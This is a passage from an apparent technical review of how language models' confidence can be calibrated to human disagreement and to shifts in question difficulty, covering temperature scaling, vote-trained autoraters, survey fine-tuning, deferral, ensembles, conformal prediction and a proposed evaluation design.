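Tao and colleagues also argue that the error left by ordinary temperature scaling grows with human disagreement. Their proof assumes that the model is about equally confident on all questions, and it holds only if that confidence is close to 1. For example, a model that always gives its top answer a probability of 0.9 is off by 0.1 on unanimous questions but has no error on questions that split 90/10. Still, error did grow with disagreement in the three combinations of model and dataset that they plotted. On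 ChaosNLI, the average gap between the model's confidence and the vote share was between 19 and 25 percentage points after scaling.

### Corrections for different amounts of data

Tao and colleagues propose several replacements, which differ mainly in the labels they require.

With full vote shares, one can fit the temperature to them instead of to the majority labels. A more flexible version, Dirichlet-Soft, replaces the vector of raw scores z with Wz + b before computing probabilities. W is a K × K matrix and b adds a constant to each score, so with three possible answers (K = 3) the method fits 12 numbers instead of one. This lets it correct specific confusions, such as labeling too many deer as horses.

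The temperature can also be fitted to single votes, using one randomly chosen person's answer to each question. By the argument about random votes above, this should give nearly the same temperature as fitting to the full shares if there are enough questions.

With only majority labels, one has to guess how much people disagree. As their guess, Tao and colleagues use ε, the average probability that the model doesn't give to the majority label. If the model gives the majority label 0.8 on average, ε is 0.2. They then smooth every label by ε and fit the temperature to the smoothed labels.

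The table shows the error against a randomly chosen person's answer, in percent. It includes two image models for ISIC 2019, a set of photographs of skin lesions, because their results differ so much.

| Correction | CIFAR-10H, ResNet-50 | ChaosNLI, RoBERTa | ISIC 2019, EfficientNet | ISIC 2019, ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.97 | 27.79 | 25.87 | 21.28 |
| Temperature, majority labels | 4.29 | 10.55 | 18.72 | 17.04 |
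| Temperature, smoothed majority labels | 1.57 | 4.16 | 9.34 | 15.49 |
| Temperature, one vote per question | 1.45 | 2.82 | 10.09 | 7.47 |
| Temperature, vote shares | 1.51 | 3.22 | 9.76 | 7.10 |
| Dirichlet-Soft, vote shares | 1.25 | 2.57 | 8.35 | 6.32 |

Across eight combinations of model and dataset, Dirichlet-Soft reduced the error by 55 to 87 percent compared with ordinary temperature scaling. The method that uses only majority labels reduced it by 9 to 77 percent. Using one vote per question always came within 0.6 percentage points of using the full vote shares. On CIFAR-10H, about 250 images were enough to fit the temperature well.

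The two medical datasets, ISIC 2019 and DermaMNIST, do not include several doctors' opinions on each image, so Tao and colleagues simulated them. They drew nine diagnoses per image for ISIC 2019 and five for DermaMNIST from a table of how often dermatologists confuse one condition with another. A simulated doctor therefore has the same chance of calling a melanoma a harmless mole whether the picture is typical or puzzling. The largest and smallest reductions for Dirichlet-Soft both come from these datasets. On the two datasets with real human votes, Dirichlet-Soft reduced the error by 71 to 84 percent and the majority-label method by 47 to 77 percent.

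The smallest improvement, 9 percent, was for the ViT model on ISIC 2019, which was much less confident in the majority labels than the simulated doctors' disagreement justified. The method treated this low confidence as a sign of disagreement and set the temperature to 3.98, whereas fitting it to the vote shares would have given 2.68. Low confidence can also result from what a model has failed to learn, and without any votes there is no way to distinguish this from human disagreement.

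More flexible corrections didn't help when they were fitted to majority labels. Fitted this way, Dirichlet-Soft's matrix had an error of 11.55 percent on ChaosNLI with RoBERTa, compared with 10.55 percent for a single temperature. Tao and colleagues also tried a separate temperature for each question, predicted from features such as the highest raw score and the entropy of the model's output. This did not improve on a single temperature in any of the eight combinations. They conclude that the labels are the limiting factor, and the evidence supports this conclusion for this measure of error.

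### Where a global correction reaches its limit

But the measure groups questions by confidence, so errors within a group can cancel, as in the earlier example of easy and hard political statements. If a model gives "true" a probability of 0.9 for both a clear statement and an ambiguous one, a correction that uses only the model's scores must give both the same new probability. The average may be right, but a user still can't tell which statement to put to a panel. A more flexible correction has the same limit, because any function gives equal outputs for equal inputs.

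If the scores do differ between clear and ambiguous questions, a correction can use that difference, but a single temperature may not fit both. Suppose 95 percent of people say "true" to the clear statements and 55 percent to the ambiguous ones, while the model gives "true" probabilities of 0.99 and 0.9. Lowering 0.99 to 0.95 requires a temperature of about 1.6, while lowering 0.9 to 0.55 requires about 11.

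On ChaosNLI, Kohli found that temperature scaling raised the entropy correlation of the model trained on majority labels only from 0.487 to 0.491. The best result for any smoothed model after temperature scaling was 0.494, far below the 0.64 from training on vote shares. The Brier scores reported by Tao and colleagues are consistent with these results. For RoBERTa on ChaosNLI, ordinary temperature scaling lowered the score from 0.650 to 0.537. Fitting the temperature to vote shares lowered it only a little further, to 0.520, although it cut the grouped error by more than two thirds.

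A temperature fitted to a few hundred single votes is therefore a good way to get average confidence right. Finding the questions that divide people requires training on votes, or perhaps fitting a correction that uses more than the model's scores. Tao's comparison doesn't include a per-question temperature fitted to human votes. Model activations would be a natural input for one, since Moore and colleagues found that they predicted human entropy much better than the models' outputs did.

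### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly use one language model to grade another's answers, because human graders are slow and expensive. A model used this way, called an autorater, typically compares two answers and picks the better one. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained autoraters to write the probability that a randomly chosen human rater would prefer the second answer.

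They used two methods with the same budget of 50,000 votes. In supervised training, the model learned to write the share of votes for B on 5,000 pairs of answers with ten votes each. In reinforcement learning, it saw 50,000 pairs with one vote each and received a reward of

1 − (p − y)²,

where p is the probability it wrote, and y is 1 if the rater preferred B and 0 otherwise. An answer without a readable probability earned nothing. This is the Brier penalty from RLCR, with one rater's preference in place of the answer key, so the model does best by writing the share π of raters who prefer B.

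The table gives the mean squared error between the stated probability and the share of ten votes on 1,000 further pairs.

| Method | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, stated probability | 0.126 | 0.182 |
| Untrained, token probabilities | 0.116 | 0.178 |
| Token probabilities with temperature scaling | 0.084 | 0.117 |
| Trained on vote shares | 0.097 | 0.114 |
| Trained on single votes | 0.076 | 0.089 |

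On Gemma, fitting a single temperature did better than supervised training on vote shares and gave a slightly lower ECE than training on single votes (0.083 against 0.088). But a temperature can't change which answer the model prefers, and the scaled model agreed with the majority on 81 percent of the pairs, compared with 87 percent for the model trained on single votes. Even the best Gemma model had a large error. Its squared error was 0.076, of which at most 0.025 came from the noise in estimating π from ten votes, so it was still off by about 0.23 or more (the square root of 0.076 − 0.025).

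Li and colleagues infer that many single votes are more useful than a few well-measured shares. This is plausible and would answer the budget question that Kohli left open. But the two groups of models also differed in training method, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the data from that of reinforcement learning.

Training also made the autoraters less sensitive to the order of the answers. If an autorater gives the probability that B is better, and then the probability that A is better with the answers swapped, the two should add up to 1. The untrained Qwen model's sums were off by 0.35 on average, and those of the one trained on single votes by 0.10. This check is useful because it needs no human data.

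A bigger problem is that Li and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of people to cast the votes, with a randomly chosen persona each time. Simulated respondents vary little in other studies, so the vote shares in this experiment may differ considerably from those of a human panel. The researchers tested the autoraters on 1,000 comparisons that three human experts had judged, and Gemma agreed with the majority 73 percent of the time, against 66 percent for GPT-4. Because that test only checks the majority answer, the experiment shows that a model can learn a distribution of preferences from single votes, but not that it learned the human distribution.

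### Training on opinion surveys

Pollsters publish the answers of thousands of real people, broken down by group, which is data the autorater experiment lacked. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) collected 3,229 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel, with the answers of 22 groups such as Southerners or Democrats. They give the model a question and a description of the group, and use its token probabilities for the options as the forecast. They train it to minimize the KL divergence from the group's actual shares, which is soft-label training with survey answers instead of annotators' labels.

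The tests used about 500 Pew questions from other survey waves, many on new topics, and 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. The error measure, the Wasserstein distance, accounts for the order of the options, so mistaking "very likely" for "somewhat likely" counts as a smaller error than mistaking it for "very unlikely".

| Forecast | Pew, before training | Pew, after | General Social Survey, before | General Social Survey, after |
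|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.196 | 0.113 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.187 | 0.115 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |
| All options equally likely | 0.178 | – | 0.208 | – |
| Another sample of people | 0.031 | – | 0.033 | – |

Before training, the smallest model was hardly better than a forecast that treats all options as equally likely. Training reduced the distance between the models' predictions and the survey results by 39 to 42 percent on the General Social Survey. For the Pew questions, the reported reduction is 32 to 46 percent, but the distances in the paper's table give 32 to 40 percent. The trained models' predictions are still about three times as far from the survey results as a new sample of people would be.

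The improvement carried over to groups that were not in the training data. Training Llama 2 7B closed an average of 47 percent of the gap between the untrained model and a new sample of people for the 22 groups in the training data, and 43 percent for groups outside it. It worked about as well for age groups, although the training data didn't break down any answers by age.

Suh and colleagues tested whether the model had only learned what Americans in general think by comparing its forecast for people at one level of education with the real answers of people at another. Among real people, answers differ more as the gap in education grows. The trained model's forecasts followed the same pattern, even though its training covered only two of the six levels. The untrained model showed no such pattern.

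More data would probably help, though slowly. A quarter of the training data gave 72 to 78 percent of the improvement. Suh and colleagues extrapolate that 25 times as much data would reduce Mistral 7B's distance to 0.07, still more than twice that of a new sample of people. All of these tests use American surveys of a similar style, so they give little evidence of how the models would do on very different questions.

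Predicting answers is hardest when nobody has asked the question before. *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) distinguishes this case from one in which a pollster has collected a few answers and wants a better estimate. Small samples are often biased as well as noisy, for example when all the respondents are students. In *Learning from Convenience Samples* (2025), small language models fine-tuned on such samples estimated the electorate's vote shares more accurately than models without fine-tuning, including GPT-4o. The advantage shrank when only 2 percent of the participants were available for training, and conventional statistical models remained highly competitive with larger random samples.

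Fine-tuning on surveys doesn't guarantee a realistic spread of answers on every question. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) tested a version of Tulu 3 70B, an instruction-tuned model, that was further trained on the World Values Survey. On one question, its simulated respondents showed no variation in any of 12 countries, although real people's answers varied substantially. Suh and colleagues started from base models, because earlier research had found them better at this task, and trained them directly on the share of people who chose each answer. Either choice might explain why their models did better, but their result is also an average over hundreds of questions, which could include a few complete failures.

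## Keeping confidence honest on hard and unfamiliar questions

All of these training and correction methods need human answers to questions like those the predictor will be used on, but considered judgments are scarcest on the hardest questions. A developer who pays for 100 hours of work can get 600 judgments that take ten minutes each, but only two or three that take a full working week. She will therefore fit the model's confidence mostly on questions that people can settle quickly, then rely on it for questions that they can't. Because of this distribution shift, a model that is well calibrated on the quick questions may be badly overconfident on the slow ones.

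### Why no method works for every shift

Suppose a model has learned from Alice's judgments of 10,000 statements about employment and now has to predict whether she will call each of a thousand statements about monetary policy true. With the same answers about employment, she could call all thousand true or all thousand false. The model has seen the same data in both cases, so it makes the same forecasts. If its average probability for "true" is p, its calibration error is 1 − p in the first case and p in the second. The larger of these is at least 0.5, even if the model learns from another million judgments about employment.

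Any guarantee about a predictor's confidence on new questions has to rest on an assumption about how they relate to the old ones. The usual assumption is exchangeability, meaning every order of the old and new questions is equally likely, as if someone had shuffled them together. It holds if the developer draws her calibration questions at random from the ones users will ask, but not if she picks the cheap ones. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) acknowledges that a shift between the calibration data and the test data invalidates its statistical guarantee.

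A weaker assumption is that only the mix of questions changes, while people's answers to any given question stay the same. The developer can then reweight her data. Suppose 900 of her 1,000 calibration questions were easy and 100 were hard, but half of the new questions are hard. She counts each hard question 5 times (0.5 / 0.1) and each easy one about 0.56 times (0.5 / 0.9). Reweighting reduces precision, because the reweighted set is only as informative as about 360 equally weighted questions. If only 10 of the 1,000 were hard, that number would fall to about 40, and if none were, reweighting would not help.

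### Deciding when to pay for the slow answer

A model that can't answer hard questions correctly might at least pass them to a slower process. In their 2019 proposal for research on iterated distillation and amplification, Evans and colleagues described a simple version of this. A fast process answers with a single call to a neural network, and a slow process splits the question into parts and makes up to n calls to the same network. The system always runs the fast process and then decides whether to run the slow one too. It could learn this decision directly if the developer runs both processes on every training question. Alternatively, the developer could calibrate the fast model, and the system would run the slow process whenever the fast model's confidence is too low. Evans and colleagues proposed this as a project for others and didn't carry it out.

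The right threshold depends on the costs. Let an error cost 100, and let the slow process cost 10 and give a wrong answer 5 percent of the time. If the fast answer is right with probability p, using it costs 100(1 − p) on average. The slow process costs 10 + 0.05 × 100 = 15. Deferring is cheaper when

100(1 − p) > 15, that is, when p < 0.85.

The table shows what happens when the stated confidence is wrong.

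| Stated confidence | Share actually right | Decision | Average cost | Cost of the better decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90% | answer | 10 | 10 |
| 0.90 | 70% | answer | 30 | 15 |
| 0.70 | 90% | defer | 15 | 10 |

A model that states 0.9 but is right 70 percent of the time loses an average of 30 per question by answering, when deferring would lose 15. Underconfidence does less harm here, because deferring never loses more than 15, while a confident wrong answer loses 100. The model in the top row is also overconfident, but its stated confidence and its accuracy are both above 0.85, so the error doesn't change whether it should answer. For deferral, calibration matters mainly near the 0.85 threshold.

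The threshold also depends on which probability the predictor gives. The 0.85 threshold applies to the probability that the fast answer is correct, but a judgment predictor usually gives the probability m that the fast answer matches the slow one. If the slow answer is right in 95 percent of the cases where the two match, and the fast answer is always wrong when they differ, the fast answer is right with probability 0.95m. The threshold for m is then 0.85 / 0.95, or about 0.89. If the aim is to predict Alice's considered judgment, whether or not it is true, the slow answer is right by definition and the threshold is 0.90.

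A more serious problem is that the slow process won't be equally reliable on all questions. If it fails on 60 percent of the hardest ones, deferring has an expected loss of 70 and only makes sense when the fast answer has less than a 30 percent chance of being right. Evans and colleagues noted that the system has to recognize questions that will benefit from more computation, and hard questions don't always benefit. Deciding when to defer therefore requires both a calibrated fast model and a forecast of the slow process's errors.

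Deferral errors can spread during distillation, because the model trains on its own answers. In the earlier example, a question splits into two parts, and both must be right. If the system defers on both, the combined answer is right 90 percent of the time. If the fast model wrongly reports a confidence of 0.9 and the system uses its answers, the combined accuracy falls to 49 percent (0.7²). The next model then learns from answers that are wrong about half the time, and a calibration test against those same answers won't reveal the problem.

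### Models that disagree with each other

One way to detect unfamiliar questions is to train an ensemble, a group of models that learn the same task from different random starting points. The training data push the models towards similar forecasts on familiar questions but constrain them less on unfamiliar ones, so their forecasts can differ more there.

Suppose five models forecast the share of people who would call the Portman claim true. If all five predict 0.6, they have probably learned that people split about 60/40 on such claims. If they predict 0.95, 0.9, 0.6, 0.35 and 0.2, the average is also 0.6, but the models evidently haven't learned how people will split. Only the second case is a reason to collect more answers. An ensemble can therefore distinguish disagreement among people from uncertainty about the forecast, which a single probability can't do.

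Averaging the forecasts also helps. For any outcome y, with p̄ as the average of the individual forecasts pᵢ,

(p̄ − y)² = average of (pᵢ − y)² − average of (pᵢ − p̄)².

The error of the averaged forecast is the models' average error minus the variance of their forecasts. If a randomly chosen person calls the claim true, the five differing models have an average Brier score of 0.247 and their forecasts have a variance of 0.087, so the averaged forecast scores 0.160. Averaging can't do worse than the models do on average, and it helps most when they disagree.

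This assumes that the models make different mistakes. Models with the same training data can learn the same false pattern and confidently give the same wrong answer. Lakshminarayanan and co-authors developed deep ensembles, a well-known version of the method. According to the 2019 proposal, they obtained calibrated uncertainty by training each network with a proper scoring rule, adding training examples altered to mislead it, and combining several networks.

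Researchers have also used ensembles to decide when to ask for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, describe an experiment by Menda and co-authors in which an imitator let its demonstrator take over when the ensemble's members disagreed enough or when its own action was too far from the demonstrator's. The resulting imitator was more robust.

### An imitator that asks for help

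Cohen, Hutter and Nanda turned the same idea into a method with mathematical guarantees. Their imitator starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator and a prior weight for each, then raises the weights of models that predict the demonstrator's choices well. At each step it considers only models whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all the more likely ones. It takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

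Suppose two plausible models of Alice remain, and they give "true" probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4. The lowest probabilities are 0.4 for "true" and 0.3 for "false". These sum to 0.7, so the imitator asks her with the remaining probability, 0.3. If both models gave 0.5, it would never ask, because her answer would be a coin flip under either model and wouldn't help show which is right.

The theorem on querying states that

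E[Σₜ θₜ³] ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12),

where θₜ is the probability of asking at step t, |A| is the number of possible actions, and w is the prior weight of the true model of the demonstrator. Since the sum is finite, the imitator must ask less and less often. The true model also stays among the plausible ones forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. If it does, the imitator's behavior converges to the demonstrator's, and events that would be extremely unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator. The result on unlikely events also requires that the environment doesn't respond differently to the same action depending on who chose it.

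The guarantee holds under distribution shift because it does not assume that future situations resemble past ones. Instead of exchangeability, it requires that the demonstrator be available whenever the imitator queries them, so training never really ends. It also requires that the list contain a model that describes the demonstrator exactly. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this second requirement is infeasible in many realistic settings, and it certainly is for Alice.

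The bounds are also extremely loose. With two possible answers, w = 0.01 and α = 0.001, the bound on the sum is about 4.8 trillion, so an imitator could ask Alice all of its first trillion questions without violating it. With the same numbers, the theorem on unlikely events is uninformative unless the event's probability under the demonstrator has thousands of zeros after the decimal point.

In a toy example, the method did far better than its bounds. The demonstrator was a travel agent who chose restaurant features for three fussy clients, each of whom would quit if the choices clearly stopped matching their taste. The imitator started with about half a million candidate models. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it queried the agent about 487 times on average (most steps didn't require a recommendation), and no client ever quit. But the true model was one of the candidates, as the theory requires,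 so the example doesn't show how well the method works when the true model is missing.

### Abstaining where people disagree

*CROWD-CALIBRATOR* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) uses disagreement among people instead of among models. The base model is RoBERTa, trained on majority labels. For language inference, a second, much smaller network learns from ChaosNLI's 100 votes per item to estimate how a crowd would split. If the base model's probabilities are too far from the estimated split, the system abstains. Most versions add the entropy of the base model's output to this distance, so that the system also abstains when the base model and the crowd are both uncertain.

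No hate speech dataset has that many votes per comment. For this task, Khurana and colleagues found annotators who had each labeled more than 2,000 comments, trained a small network to imitate each annotator, and combined the predictions.

The system could answer 76 percent of 312 ChaosNLI items at 80 percent accuracy, while a threshold on the base model's own confidence allowed 62 percent. At 90 percent accuracy, the figures were 36 and 8 percent. The table compares the two methods by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

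| Test data | Base model's confidence | Best version of Crowd-Calibrator |
|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| WANLI (unseen language inference) | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ANLI (unseen language inference) | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Hate speech, same sources as training | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Davidson (unseen hate speech) | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Founta (unseen hate speech) | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| HateCheck (unseen hate speech) | 0.56 | 0.83 |

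The large gain on HateCheck is encouraging, but for the unseen hate speech data the researchers chose the group of annotators that gave the best results on each dataset, which a developer facing new questions couldn't do. The result on ANLI, whose questions were written to fool language models, is more worrying. The base model was slightly more confident when it was wrong than when it was right. Crowd-Calibrator improved on this, but its confidence scores were still only about as good as guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones. That isn't too surprising, since the crowd estimator takes its input from the base model's internal activations, so a question that causes errors in one may cause errors in the other.

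Whether a model should abstain also depends on the target. If 50 percent of people would call a comment hateful and the model predicts 50 percent, it has forecast the human answer distribution perfectly. The version with entropy may still abstain. Abstaining makes sense for a moderation system that must give a single verdict, but it would waste time in a system that defers to a panel, because the panel would only confirm the even split.

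### Answering with a set

Instead of abstaining, a model can name several answers. Conformal prediction chooses the set so that it contains the right answer with a stated probability, however bad the model is. For a coverage of 90 percent, it works as follows:

1. Take 99 questions that the model hasn't trained on, and record the probability it gave to each person's actual answer.
2. Find the tenth lowest of these 99 probabilities, say 0.15.
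3. For a new question, output every answer to which the model gives at least 0.15.

If the model gives "follows" a probability of 0.6, "neutral" 0.3 and "contradicts" 0.1, the set contains "follows" and "neutral". The method works because the new question is exchangeable with the other 99. The probability the model gives to the new question's answer is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the probabilities for all 100 answers, so it falls below the threshold at most 10 percent of the time.

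The guarantee applies to whatever label the developer used in the first step. Suppose 60 percent of people choose "true" on every question and the model predicts that share perfectly. If the developer used majority labels, all 99 recorded probabilities are 0.6, so the set contains only "true". That set always includes the majority answer but includes a randomly chosen person's answer only 60 percent of the time.

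Stutz, Guha Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, found this problem in a model that sorts photographs of skin into 419 conditions. Dermatologists often disagree on these diagnoses. The researchers aimed for a coverage of 73 percent, roughly the share of cases in which the model's top three guesses included the majority diagnosis. When they used majority labels to set the threshold for including a condition, the resulting sets of possible diagnoses covered only 62 percent of the dermatologists' aggregated opinion. They then drew ten labels for each case in proportion to that opinion and used those to set the threshold instead. Coverage rose to the target, and the average set grew from 2.66 to 4.57 conditions. Larger sets are less convenient, but the smaller ones had missed conditions that the dermatologists considered likely.

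Ten labels for the same case are not independent evidence, so a method set for 90 percent coverage can guarantee only 80 percent, although it came close to 90 in experiments. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a different statistical construction that uses all the labels and keeps the full 90 percent guarantee.

Neither version protects against distribution shift. When Stutz and colleagues set a threshold for 90 percent coverage on ordinary photographs, then tested it on distorted ones, coverage fell to slightly above 80 percent. Adding distorted photographs to the calibration data raised coverage again, but that requires knowing the shift in advance. The researchers suggest that reweighting techniques by Tibshirani and co-authors could adapt their method to shift, though these would still require overlap between the old and new questions.

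The guarantee is also an average over questions, so 90 percent coverage can mean 100 percent on the easiest four fifths and 50 percent on the rest. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem in systems that can decline to answer, in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. The standard method uses a single threshold that should keep the error rate among answered questions within a set limit. When the mix of groups shifted, the error rate exceeded that limit in up to 47 percent of trials.

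One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each combination of subject and difficulty, with a fallback to broader groups. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, two of three language models then stayed within the budget in all 500 trials, but the share of questions they answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. Including difficulty was crucial, because without it budget violations returned to 11 percent. On the harder MMLU-Pro, the same two models either abstained on every question or still slightly exceeded the budget.

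Setting a separate threshold for each difficulty level runs into the shortage of slow judgments again. To be 95 percent sure that the error rate in a group is at most 10 percent, a developer needs at least 29 answers from that group without a single mistake (0.9²⁹ is about 0.047). Checking 29 answers takes 29 hours if each judgment takes an hour, but more than half a year if each takes a week. If any of the answers is wrong, the developer needs more than 29.

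### From easy questions to hard ones

Researchers therefore need to test whether a language model's confidence is as reliable on hard questions as on easy ones. The clearest recent test is in *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (She, Deng and colleagues, 2026). In their system, Qwen2.5-32B answers a medical question directly if the gap between its two highest answer probabilities is large enough. Otherwise, it first reads five retrieved documents, which corresponds to the slow process. AUROC here measures how well the gap separates right answers from wrong ones.

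| Questions | Accuracy without documents | Accuracy with documents | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (US licensing exam) | 72.2% | 74.6% | 0.78 |
| MMLU-Pro, health and biology | 80.8% | 79.4% | 0.89 |
| MedXpertQA (specialist level) | 14.8% | 26.0% | 0.51 |

The model's confidence was informative on questions where the documents hardly mattered, but it was useless where they helped most. Asking the model to rate its certainty didn't help on the specialist questions. Checking whether five further attempts gave the same answer didn't help either, because the model tended to repeat the same mistake. Attempts to correct the confidence, for instance by giving more weight to specialist questions that resembled the exam questions, raised AUROC from 0.506 to 0.507 at best. The reweighting identified the specialist questions as unfamiliar, but rated them all about equally unfamiliar.

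Larger models had similar problems. The AUROC of their stated certainty fell from 0.87 on MedQA to 0.61 on MedXpertQA for Qwen3.7-Plus, from 0.84 to 0.54 for GLM-5.1, and from 0.82 to 0.53 for MiniMax-M2.5. The AUROCs of DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6 were close to chance even on MedQA, so difficulty can't fully explain their results. Some of these numbers are very uncertain. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro got only 8 of 200 MedQA questions wrong, so its AUROC has a standard error of about 0.1.

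She and colleagues describe the confidence on the exam questions as "well calibrated", but AUROC measures only ranking. A model that stated a confidence of 0.15 for every specialist question and got 15 percent of them right would be perfectly calibrated, yet its AUROC would be 0.5. Under the cost rule above, it would defer every time, which is reasonable. The researchers likewise recommend always retrieving when calibration on the target questions is unknown. Deferral thus depends less on ranking the hard questions correctly than on whether average confidence falls when accuracy drops from 72 to 15 percent, which none of the researchers' measures captures.

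Other recent tests do measure calibration, but they vary the subject of the questions without deliberately varying the difficulty. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) trains a separate companion model to estimate a language model's confidence. After training on mathematics, it had an ECE of 0.104 on factual questions, compared with 0.354 for RLCR, which adds a Brier penalty to the reward. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to state its confidence both before and after reasoning. The first estimate would be useful for deferral because it is available before the model spends time on the question. Training on mathematics improved calibration on two other question sets, GPQA and TriviaQA, but errors remained, and the paper calls calibration challenging when questions differ from the training data.

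A correction can also do harm when the questions change. *Binary Agreement* tested one that uses token probabilities to predict how often a model's attempts agree. It had a low ECE on familiar data, but when applied to different mathematics data, it did worse than the uncorrected token probabilities, apparently because the relationship it had learned didn't hold there.

*Alvorada-Bench* (2025) reports more encouraging results. On Brazilian university entrance exams, language models were right more than 90 percent of the time when they reported little uncertainty, and their accuracy fell steadily as their reported uncertainty rose. The models also reported more uncertainty on questions they rated as difficult, although both measures were self-reported. These results show that confidence can be informative across a range of exam questions, but they resemble the upper rows of the medical table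 more than the bottom one, because the models didn't have to apply confidence learned on easy exams to much harder ones.

### A test with the slowest judgments hidden

All of these tests compare confidence with an answer key. For a judgment predictor, the corresponding test would hide the slowest human judgments, train on the rest, and check calibration at each level of difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends a continuous measure of difficulty, and the time people need before they are satisfied with their answer is one. A feasible version could use 600 questions:

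1. Collect quick guesses on every question, and have four people research each one for as long as they like, up to a day. Record how long they take and the probability they finally report.
2. Sort the questions into thirds by the time that two of the four people took. Grade forecasts only against the other two people's answers, so that the sorting doesn't depend on the answers used for grading.
3. Set aside half of the questions in each third for grading. Train one predictor on the quick guesses and on the considered judgments from the faster two thirds. Train another on equally many considered judgments, spread over all three thirds.
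4. For each third, report the continuous ranked probability score, the coverage and width of the 80 percent ranges, and the average cost under a deferral rule with fixed prices. Include the cost of always deferring for comparison.

The slowest third would supply 200 judgments for grading, from two people on each of 100 questions. If the judgments were independent, the standard error of an 80 percent coverage rate would be just under three percentage points. It would be somewhat larger because two people answer each question, but still small enough to detect a fall to 65 percent. If the judgments took an hour on average, all 2,400 would require a little over a year of full-time work. The slow judgments from 2018 could be used for a cheap rehearsal, but they hardly differ from the fast ones.

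If the predictor trained without the slowest judgments has lower coverage on the slowest third than the other predictor, the shift has made it overconfident. If its ranges widen there and its coverage stays near 80 percent, it has detected that the questions are hard without being able to answer them, which was the goal of the 2018 project. It could also pass this test by giving wide ranges for everything, so its ranges on the fastest third need to stay narrow.
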